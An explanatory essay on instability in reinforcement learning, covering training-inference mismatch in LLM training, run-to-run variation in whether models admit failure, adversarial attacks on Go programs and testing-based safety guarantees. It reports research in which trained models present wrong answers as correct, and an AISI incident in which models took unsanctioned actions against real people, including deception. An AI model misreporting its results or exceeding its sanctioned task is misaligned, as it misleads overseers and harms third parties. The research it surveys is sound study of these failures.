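Collapse has many possible causes, including poor hyperparameters and a badly designed reward, so a mismatch between training and inference that accompanies it may be a symptom rather than the cause. The clearest test is to remove the mismatch and change nothing else. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) did this with VeXact, an inference engine that uses the trainer's own model code and always adds numbers in the same order. Its probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit.

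The first comparison used REINFORCE on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. With vLLM, a widely used inference engine, the run improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same training kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a competition mathematics reward of 0.534. This comparison used one seed per engine, but a smaller model trained with GRPO showed the same difference between engines on three seeds.

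The GRPO runs also show how the damage happens. GRPO uses PPO's clipped ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The trainer can recompute the old probability, or the inference engine can pass on the value it used when it sampled the token.

If the trainer recomputes the probability, the ratio compares the new policy with one that didn't generate the answers. In the experiment this skewed the updates, especially for tokens with a negative advantage. The training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. The average divergence between successive policies, the usual warning sign, stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward had fallen by half by then.

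Passing on the original probability corrects the denominator of the ratio, but the trainer still computes the numerator. An update can therefore raise a token's probability as computed by the trainer without raising it in the engine that generates the next answers. The reward in these runs dropped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the VeXact run held at about 0.93. Over the first ten training steps, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage. With VeXact, none did, which is surprising because all tokens share the same parameters and an update for one can shift another.

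### Three ways to deal with it

One remedy corrects the updates by multiplying each token's gradient by $k = p/q$, where $p$ is the token's probability in the training engine and $q$ its probability in the inference engine. Tokens that the inference engine sampled too often then count for less. The correction is unbiased for each token given the text before it, but a few tokens can get very large weights. A token with $q = 0.001$ and $p = 0.5$ gets a weight of 500. Yu and colleagues calculated that, for their trained model, the upper bound on the noise was more than twenty times as large with exact correction as with no correction.

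Most corrections therefore cap the weight, and the question is where. Yu and colleagues showed that

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the odds of the token in the training engine divided by its odds in the inference engine. Suppose the trainer's odds are three times the sampler's. For a token with $p = 0.1$ the weight is 2.8, and for one with $p = 0.99$ it is only 1.02. A fixed cap of 2 would cut the first and ignore the second, although the engines disagree equally about both. Yu and colleagues capped $e^{\varepsilon}$ instead, which gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they trained. In the VeXact experiments, a cap on individual tokens combined with a rule that discards answers with too much accumulated mismatch came close to the mismatch-free run. Without such a run for comparison, though, a developer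 has to find the thresholds by trial and error.

The second remedy reduces the rounding error. Most training uses a 16-bit number format called BF16, which has 8 bits for the range of sizes it can represent and 7 for precision, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 format has 10 bits of precision, and its next number after 1 is about 1.0010. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that switching to FP16 in both engines made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. The mismatch over whole answers matters because small errors compound. If the engines' log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the probabilities of an 8,000-token answer differ by a factor of about 3,000.

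Qi and colleagues tested the remedies on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a reliable training method should bring accuracy close to 100%. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping token weights delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Weighting and filtering whole answers prevented the collapse, but learning was slow and accuracy stopped rising at 95%. A basic policy gradient in FP16 reached 99%.

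FP16 can't represent values above about 66,000, and very small gradients round to zero unless the program scales them up first. Qi and colleagues expect these limits to be harder to manage in extremely large models. They also found that BF16 training became fully stable when the inference engine used 32-bit numbers, but inference was then almost three times slower. They call precision the root cause of the mismatch, but VeXact removed the mismatch by making the training and inference calculations identical, so it seems to require both coarse rounding and different software.

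*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues from its experiments that the mismatch changes during training and is not a fixed numerical flaw. The experiments also indicate that halving the learning rate at intervals, down to a set minimum, keeps the mismatch at a safe level. Qi and colleagues' runs fit part of this account, because the mismatch grew before every collapse. Sometimes one engine ended up giving a token a probability near 1 while the other gave it a probability near 0. A loop in which biased updates push the network towards values where rounding matters more would explain the growth, but Qi and colleagues only suspect something like this.

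Even with perfectly corrected updates, the developer optimises the policy as the training engine computes it but deploys it as the inference engine computes it. The other remedies remove this mismatch.

### Collapse on stored data

Language models can also collapse when no inference engine takes part in training. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six code models on 8,321 programs that people had submitted to 609 programming problems, along with their recorded test results, so no new programs had to be written or checked. Most of the models improved. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, did best after four passes through the data, but by the seventh it solved none of the benchmark's problems. Models of every family and size collapsed in a similar way.

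The warning sign was high variance in the log-probabilities that the model gave to the stored programs. The variance stayed below 0.12 in runs with very low learning rates and passed 3,000 in two of the runs that collapsed. The training objective may explain this, because it rewards lowering the log-probability of a wrong program without limit. When a model generates its own training data, this soon stops because the model no longer produces programs it has learned to avoid, but stored programs come back on every pass.

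Anand and colleagues recommend monitoring the variance and stopping early. This takes some judgement, because the variance also rose in the runs that learned most, and a run whose variance stayed low did not improve.

### What the reward leaves open

A run that avoids collapse can still differ from other runs in ways that the reward does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) called the general problem underspecification, where many models satisfy the training objective equally well but behave differently in other respects. The walker's reward is underspecified too, since two gaits of equal speed and effort receive the same reward. A language model has a much wider range of behaviour that the reward may not measure.

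Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied one such behaviour that matters for safety. A model that fails at a task may acknowledge the failure, end without comment, or present the wrong result as correct. People who oversee the model have much more information when it acknowledges the failure.

Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A program can check any answer exactly. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest reports of failure, then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, so an honest report of failure got the same reward as a false claim of success. Following several recent training recipes, they applied no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

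Across 20 repeated training runs, each tested with 480 answers to 20 fixed problems, the solve rate ranged from 0.340 to 0.490. The admission rate, meaning the share of completed wrong answers that acknowledged the failure, ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. Its standard deviation was 0.185, compared with 0.047 for the solve rate. The two rates were essentially uncorrelated, so a developer who picked the run that solved the most problems would have learned nothing about how often it admitted failure. False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of the failures, depending on the run.

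Chance in the test explains little of the variation between runs. Each run produced roughly 280 wrong answers, and if these were independent, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.03 in the admission rate. The choice of problems could have mattered more, because Feng and colleagues had picked 20 on which the starting model failed and admitted it. But on 80 other problems the admission rate ranged just as widely, from 0.12 to 0.88. The measure relies on a search for set phrases, which agreed with a human reader on 80 of 97 answers. Broader searches narrowed the spread but did not remove it.

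Two more sets of 20 runs showed the same pattern. In one, a one-billion-parameter model from a different family had admission rates from 0.072 to 0.903 and solve rates from 0.375 to 0.492. In the other, where the task was to find the shortest route through a grid, admission rates ranged from 0 to 0.986 while solve rates stayed between 0.46 and 0.61.

### Rounding errors and later luck

Feng and colleagues then looked for the smallest change that could produce such differences. Each update uses 32 answers, which a graphics card can process all at once or in smaller groups, adding up the gradients from each group. The total is mathematically the same either way, and only the rounding differs. The researchers kept the seed and the order of the problems fixed and changed only the grouping.

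| Answers processed at once | Groups per update | Admission rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.186 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.836 | 0.435 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.787 | 0.412 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.848 | 0.365 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.327 |

The rates follow no steady trend with group size, so a developer couldn't use the table to choose a good grouping. From the same starting state, two groupings gave updates that differed by about 2%. When Feng and colleagues repeated one grouping exactly, all five repetitions matched bit for bit. Changing the model of graphics card lowered the admission rate from 0.787 to 0.204, while the solve rate stayed similar.

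The outcome was also still undecided halfway through training. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the optimiser and the random number generators, and continued it ten times with different random draws. The ten copies ended with admission rates from 0.112 to 0.880, the widest spread in eight such tests. Four of the eight tracked a neutral code phrase instead of an admission, and the median standard deviation across all eight was 0.10. Capability varied more in this test than in the main experiment, with the ten copies solving between 46% and 72% of a separate set of problems.

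### Why admission drifts

To test whether admitting failure was a special case, Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with an arbitrary phrase, "Thanks for the question." They put it at the start of half the fine-tuning examples, regardless of whether the solution was right, and the reward ignored it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 0.90 across 20 runs. In a second version, every problem ended with a marker, A or B, and the phrase appeared in all the A examples and none of the B examples. The reward still ignored the phrase, but all 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and all but one still did at step 300.

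Feng and colleagues conclude that a behaviour drifts when training only weakly determines when it should occur. The comparison with the markers supports this well, but some of their other controls complicate it because the wording mattered too. They trained versions of the model to end its failures with one of two admissions or one of two irrelevant sentences, including one about a copper kettle. The standard deviations ranged from 0.088 for the kettle sentence to 0.229 for one of the admissions, and the other irrelevant sentence varied more than the other admission.

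Another possible explanation is the way GRPO assigns credit. Admissions occur only in failed answers, and when another answer in the group succeeds, the update makes every token of the failed one less probable, including the admission. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from this penalty raised the admission rate by 0.19 on average. Three larger experiments with 15 or 20 pairs detected no such gain, and the spread between runs remained even when the penalty was removed altogether.

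Training runs seem to diverge late in the answer. In nearly all failed attempts, the model reached a point where it could have begun to report the failure, and the runs differed in what came next. In the fine-tuning examples, a report of failure always began on a new paragraph. When the researchers inserted that paragraph break, the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs fell from 0.156 to 0.069. Adding a message that the answer was wrong made the runs no more consistent. The result depends on the format, since larger models that reported failure within the running text had a different weak point. It also doesn't show whether a model that failed to report its error had detected it.

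### How far the result extends

These are small models and artificial tasks, and the contrast between admission and capability weakens in larger models, where the skill that the reward was meant to teach also varies between runs. Across 19 runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, admission ranged from 0 to 0.770 and the solve rate from 0.150 to 0.561. For a model with 32 billion parameters, Feng and colleagues asked for honest reports in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model to give them. Over eight runs, admission ranged from 0.056 to 0.628 by phrase search and from 0.173 to 1.000 by an estimate calibrated by readers, while the solve rate ranged from 0.302 to 0.619.

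The variation between runs also differed with the algorithm and the length of training. Eight runs with a stabilised form of PPO had admission rates between 0.673 and 0.814, a much narrower range than GRPO's. These rates still varied about 3.5 times as much as the runs' solve rates. The PPO runs also solved fewer problems, so the algorithm may not be the reason for the narrower range. Among the runs that continued past 300 steps, three of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs had almost stopped admitting failure by step 600, so their rates were similar again. At the same step, the admission rates of five 7-billion-parameter runs still ranged from 0 to 0.918.

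Some models were stable. Gemma-2-2B and a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model did not vary widely between runs in how often they admitted failure. Phi-4 admitted failure at a high rate in every run, although its solve rate varied considerably. However, each test had only three runs, and if one run in five gives a very different result, three runs will miss it about half the time. These results show that the instability is not universal, but there are too few runs to tell which models avoid it.

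### Anchoring, and what it costs

Feng and colleagues' remedy penalises the model for drifting away from the starting model when it gets a problem wrong. For each token in a wrong but properly formatted answer, the penalty is proportional to

$$e^{r} - r - 1, \qquad r = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_\theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the token's probability under the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ its probability now. If the two are equal, the penalty is zero. If the current probability is half the original, the formula gives 0.31, and if it is a tenth of the original, 6.7. Correct answers carry no penalty, so the model can still learn from its successes.

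| Setting | Pairs of runs | SD of admission, without anchoring | SD of admission, with anchoring | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.189 | 0.089 | −6 points |
| Countdown, 7 billion parameters | 19 | 0.281 | 0.090 | +7 points |

On the shortest-route task, anchoring cut the standard deviation by about 70% and lowered the solve rate by about 8 points. Part of the reduction in standard deviation may come from slower learning. Unanchored Countdown runs had a standard deviation of 0.139 at step 150, when they solved about as many problems as the anchored runs did at step 300. Compared with that value, anchoring reduced the standard deviation by 36% instead of by half.

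The loss in solve rate is hard to avoid because the penalty acts on the same tokens the model learns from. The penalty had no detectable effect when applied only to the end of the answer or to the 16 tokens around the point where a report would begin. When applied only to the failed reasoning, it produced almost the full reduction in spread and the same loss in solve rate. In runs that had used anchoring from the start, keeping it on after step 150 halved the later divergence between copies. Introducing it at a midpoint in runs trained without it did not produce a statistically clear reduction.

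A more direct approach is to reward honest reports, which works if developers know in advance which behaviour they want and can score it. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model still shows. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with code, rewarding reports could not restore them once they had disappeared from the model's answers.

Anchoring preserves the starting model's habits, good or bad. The 7-billion-parameter starting model had been candid about failure, so its runs admitted failure 80% of the time with anchoring, compared with 32% without it. On the shortest-route task, the starting model had acknowledged only 9 failures out of 75, and anchoring did not raise the average. Feng and colleagues also cite a June 2026 finding by Golechha, Black and Bloom that a similar penalty can make a model's written reasoning less faithful to how it reached its answer when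 the task allows cheating.

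## How a finished policy varies in use

Once a developer freezes the parameters of a trained policy and deploys it, the results of other training runs no longer matter. The same policy can still succeed in one episode and fail in the next. Better training can reduce some of this rollout variability, but some comes from the task or the machine that runs the policy.

### Where the variation comes from

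If the program draws the frozen walker's torques from bell curves, two episodes differ from the first step. The developer can remove this variation by always using the centre of each curve, but the simulator will still start every episode from a slightly different pose. A real robot also faces sensor errors, motors that deliver slightly too much or too little torque, and uneven floors. Atari researchers imitate this kind of noise by making the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), the chance of a repeat was 25%.

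To measure one source of variation, the developer keeps the others fixed. A hundred episodes from exactly the same pose with random torques show the effect of the random choices, and a hundred from varied poses without random choices show the effect of the starting pose.

In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) offer a way to tell which part of the spread in returns training could remove. In some environments, noise spreads every policy's returns equally, as when a faulty sensor adds random amounts to the reward, and training can't reduce the spread. In others, the spread depends on the policy. For example, a walker that takes short strides may survive a slip that topples a faster one, so training can favour the steadier gait even though the slips are part of the task.

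| Source of variation | What can reduce its effect | What stays with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | Always taking the most probable action | Games such as poker, where predictable play loses |
| Randomness in the environment | Training a policy that recovers from disturbances | Events that no policy could survive |
| Starting conditions | Training from a wider range of starts | Starts from which every policy fails |
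| Conditions unlike training | Training on more varied conditions | Situations that make the task itself impossible |
| Opponents or inputs chosen to exploit the policy | Training against many attackers | Attacks that no player could counter |
| The computing system | Software that always does the arithmetic in the same order | Nothing, since this source lies outside the task |

### A hundred games per agent

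In *Let's Play Again*, Clary and colleagues trained PPO and two related algorithms, A2C and ACKTR, on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each algorithm on each game. They froze the 150 resulting agents and had each one play its game 100 times. The games did not randomly repeat the agents' actions, so much of the variation across an agent's 100 plays probably came from its own random choice of actions.

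On Q\*bert, the scores of the A2C agents fell into two clusters. The average score, 2,425, lay between the clusters and was among the rarest. Agents trained with PPO or ACKTR did not show this pattern, so the game was probably not the cause, and a different training method could remove it.

PPO's scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. The published average of 209.3 has a standard error of only 3.2, but if that standard error comes from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game's score is about 100 points.

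In one set of ten agents, every agent had almost the same spread of scores. A researcher who ran each agent for one game would have seen ten different scores and might have attributed the differences to the training runs, although the variation lay within each agent. In Space Invaders, by contrast, the agents differed from one another, and two clusters of scores appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the results of all ten.

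Variation between rollouts can also lead developers to choose the wrong agent. Suppose one agent scores 100 in every game, and another averages 95 with a standard deviation of 10. Over ten games, the second agent's best score will be about 110, so a developer who compares best scores will choose the agent that is worse and less predictable. Comparing averages reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because averages over a few games also vary. Playing more games reduces that variation, and takes much less compute than training more agents.

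Clary and colleagues object to the word "instability" for these results because it implies that something has gone wrong. They regard wide variation as the expected behaviour of such agents, at least on Atari games.

### Similar averages, different spreads

Flageat and colleagues compared policies trained on the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks by SAC, TD3, an evolution strategy (ES) and R-ES, their own variant of ES. R-ES runs each altered copy of the network 32 times and rewards both a high average and a small standard deviation. In separate experiments, they added noise to the actions, observations, rewards or policy parameters, using the same noise in training and testing. They trained ten policies per setting and ran each one 256 times, with SAC's random choice of actions switched off.

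They measured spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the returns from their median. Half of the episodes have returns within one MAD of the median, and a few extreme episodes barely affect the MAD.

With noisy observations on HalfCheetah, TD3 and R-ES had similar average returns (2,858 and 2,947), but TD3's returns varied more, with a MAD of 230 compared with 127 for R-ES. A table of average returns would not show this difference.

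R-ES also shows that training can reduce the spread. On HalfCheetah, its MAD was 27% to 35% lower than that of plain ES in all five noise settings. Its average return was higher than plain ES's in four of those settings and about seven points lower in the fifth. But with only the standard randomness, SAC averaged 5,656 on HalfCheetah, more than twice as much as R-ES, so a developer who chose R-ES for its steadiness would have given up a lot of speed. That tradeoff didn't arise on Ant with noisy observations, where both evolution strategies averaged about 4,600 while SAC and TD3 stayed near zero.

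Flageat and colleagues conclude that evolution strategies (ES) give more consistent policies under every kind of noise. Their results support this on Ant, but on HalfCheetah, TD3's returns varied less than plain ES's, as measured by MAD, in four of the five settings.

To rank policies, they recommend subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average:

$$\mathrm{LCB} = \text{average return} - \alpha \times \mathrm{MAD}$$

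The user sets $\alpha$, and a higher value favours consistency. The name "lower confidence bound" is a little misleading because the score has no stated confidence level. The choice of $\alpha$ can decide which algorithm scores higher. On Ant with only the standard randomness, SAC averaged 7,269 with a MAD of 1.7, and R-ES averaged 5,156 with a MAD of 0.11. R-ES scores higher only if $\alpha$ is above about 1,300. Flageat and colleagues show the comparison at $\alpha = 2{,}000$, but few users would give up about 2,000 points of return to reduce the MAD from 1.7 to 0.11.

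Two episodes with the same return can also involve quite different behavior. If a kitchen robot takes a new route to the fridge every morning, the people around it can't learn to keep out of its way, even if it always makes a good breakfast. Flageat and colleagues therefore also measured how much the robots' foot contact with the ground varied between episodes. R-ES did well on this measure in the Ant task, although its training objective covered only returns.

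### The breakfast robot that starts fires

Flageat and colleagues motivate their work with two imaginary breakfast robots with the same average return. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while the other always cooks a slightly worse breakfast. However, if the first robot's good breakfasts all earn the same score, its median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero, because more than half of its results equal the median, so its lower confidence bound is the same as the steady robot's for every value of $\alpha$.

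The common measures differ more clearly when failures are rarer and worse. Suppose two robots average 60 points per morning. The steady one scores 60 every morning. The erratic one scores 100 on 98 mornings out of 100 and −1,900 on the other two, when it starts a kitchen fire.

| Measure | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 60 |
| Median | 60 | 100 |
| Interquartile mean | 60 | 100 |
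| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| MAD | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between 5th and 95th percentiles | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 280 |
| CVaR, worst half of episodes | 60 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of episodes | 60 | −700 |
| Share of episodes with a fire | 0% | 2% |

The median and the interquartile mean differ between the two robots, but both are higher for the one that starts fires. The fires are too rare to affect the interquartile range, the MAD or the percentile gap. They do raise the standard deviation, but rare high scores would raise it too. A third robot that scored 20 on 98 mornings and 2,020 on the other two would also have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 280.

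CVaR ranks the robots correctly, and the gap between them widens when it covers a smaller share of the worst episodes. The share of episodes with a fire is the most direct measure, and it works even if the reward function fails to penalise fires, but someone has to define the harm in advance. All of these measures depend on a fire happening during the test. Thirty episodes, the number Chan and colleagues ran for each policy, would contain no fire about 55% of the time.

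### Conditions the policy never met

In the cases so far, the noise in use has matched the noise in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests Atari agents on a total of 32 variations of 17 games they had already learned. Each algorithm had three trained agents, and each agent played 30 evaluation games. Scores fell on most of the variations, even though many of the changes made the games simpler. The paper attributes this to the agents having learned shortcuts, relying on cues that happened to work in the original game.

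The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the worst quarter of results, so the drop can't come from a few disastrous games alone. A policy can also fail the same way every time under new conditions. Its rollout variability is then zero, and repeating the original test would never reveal the problem. More varied training can help with changes the developer thinks of, so the range of conditions a safety guarantee covers matters as much as the failure rate.

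### Opponents who look for the weak spot

An opponent can search for a policy's weaknesses, which random noise hits only by chance. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players cooperate. One frozen policy, trained by playing with itself, earned 240 points with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The method used to find such partners is meant to exclude those that merely sabotage the game. In experiments on another game, policies trained against partners that exposed their weaknesses were more robust.

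Go is a harder test, because the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking program trains against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only how to beat it. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it, apparently because KataGo misjudges whether the ring is in danger. The attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version that used 4,096 search steps per move, although KataGo is already superhuman with 64. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

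Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from hand-made positions that contained such rings. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the original network design caused the blind spot.

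| Defence | Attacker trained against it | Program's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
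| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker, and the program that went through nine rounds beat every earlier attacker. The defences also made new attacks harder to find. The new ring attack took about 1,400 days of computing on one graphics processor to train, and it won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096 steps. That training still used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program the attack beat.

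People can easily learn to defend against these attacks, so the weakness isn't inherent to the game. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its weaknesses. They suggest training against a much larger variety of attackers, or updating the program while it is in use so that attackers face a changing policy. Updating it would undermine any guarantee based on tests of one fixed policy.

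Freezing a policy makes it easier to test but also easier to attack, because an attacker can practise against a copy until they find a method that wins, then use it every time. A failure rate measured against ordinary opponents therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate against an opponent who has studied the policy.

### One question, eighty answers

A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. At a setting called temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The most common answer appeared only 78 times.

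All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Each later token depends on the text before it, so two answers that differ by one token can keep diverging for the rest of their length.

A server processes questions in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which varies unpredictably. The software may add numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding. If the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can swap them. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics card 1,000 times and got the same result every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that parallel processor cores cause the variation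 by finishing in an unpredictable order.

A fixed seed doesn't help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it controls the random draws, while the rounding depends on the server. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new calculations, up from 26.

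These differences can change test results as well as wording. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which a model's accuracy on the same set of questions varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. Training might make a model less sensitive to rounding, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines whether fine-tuning can widen the gap between the two most probable tokens so that they swap less often. But the variation comes from the serving software, and a model may answer some questions differently on a busy server than when tested alone. A safety guarantee for a language model therefore has to specify the serving software as part of the system.

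### Ten attempts at the same task

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests the most capable language models by giving them the same task several times. One task is a simulated attack on a company's computer network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all 10.

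A tester who tried only once would have had a 70% chance of concluding that the model could not do the task. An attacker can try again, and a 30% chance of success per attempt becomes a 66% chance of at least one success over three independent attempts. The average number of steps therefore understates the danger. Three successes in ten would be useless for a task that people want done reliably, such as driving a car, but may be enough for a harmful capability.

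A long task also magnifies small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps had to succeed independently, a model that managed each one 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that managed each step 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Real attempts are less simple, because a model can retry a step or find another way around it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 7% to 65%. These tests also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because any language model that draws its tokens at random will vary between attempts.

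Harmful behaviour can vary in the same way. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber-security test in July, with seven models and two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

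The overall rate was 8%, but it differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Even 9 in 43 is hard to interpret as the failure rate of a frozen policy, because conditions changed between runs. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that the task was impossible within the rules, although similar behaviour also occurred in runs without that mistake. The runs also influenced one another, because one model left accounts and other material online that later runs found and used.

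A simulation can start every run from the same state so that one run doesn't affect the next. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

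## Guarantees from testing

If a developer freezes a trained walker, runs it for 3,000 episodes and sees no falls, that looks like good evidence that the walker rarely falls. The argument that instability weakens such evidence has four premises.

Test results apply only to the policy and conditions tested. If a walking robot never falls on a flat simulated floor, that is weak evidence that it will stay upright on a slippery one. Retraining produces a different policy, and the old policy's test results do not carry over to it. Returns also swing during training, so developers usually save many versions and keep the best, whose high score may be partly luck. Even a fixed policy's results vary between episodes, so developers need a great many clean episodes to show that falls are rare.

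If all this is true, a test record for a deep reinforcement learning agent covers less than it seems to and goes out of date easily. Ordinary software also has to work in untested conditions, and its results can vary with its inputs. The claim that deep reinforcement learning is worse therefore depends mostly on retraining and on choosing among candidates.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much results can change within one training run. They took 4,547 starting layouts from the training log of an agent that parks a simulated car and reran each one with the finished agent. The outcome changed in 91 layouts. The finished agent passed 71 that were logged as failures, about 60% of all logged failures, and failed 20 that were logged as passes. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since agents usually take random actions during training. But a developer who relied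 on the log would have expected many failures that no longer occurred and missed some new ones.

### Certifying one frozen policy

A developer can avoid much of this by freezing one policy and certifying only that policy, as a lift company certifies only the program in the controller. If three of ten training runs produce a walker that can't stand, the developer discards those three, tests one of the others and copies its parameters into every robot. Run-to-run variation then resembles a factory's scrap rate, raising production costs without making the finished products less safe.

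This is a good answer to the claim that deep reinforcement learning is unsafe because its results depend on the seed. It does not address updates, new conditions, variation between episodes, or how the developer chose the policy.

Most products change after testing. A robot may get a new sensor, or its developer may want to train out an unexpected kind of fall. An engineer who changes the text on a lift's display can show from the program that the change doesn't affect the door interlock, so the interlock's test results still hold. A policy network has no such separate parts, and a single update can turn a robot that walks well into one that falls, so even a small correction is a reason to repeat the whole test.

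Freezing the policy also does nothing to the world around it, where floors wear smooth, motors weaken and opponents like KataGo's attackers keep practising.

### Three divided by the number of trials

For variation between episodes, the question is how many clean episodes a developer needs. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A developer who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

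$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. So 3,000 episodes without a fall support the claim that the walker falls in at most 1 in 1,000 episodes. If the walker fell once during the test, the same claim would require about 4,740 episodes.

Running enough tests is easy in a simulator, but machines that can kill people require far more testing. To show that a system fails at most once per billion hours, a developer needs about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years.

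*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait 10 billion hours on average, over a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. The paper is about ordinary programs, but the same calculation applies to a neural network, and instability doesn't increase the testing time needed for a policy that never changes.

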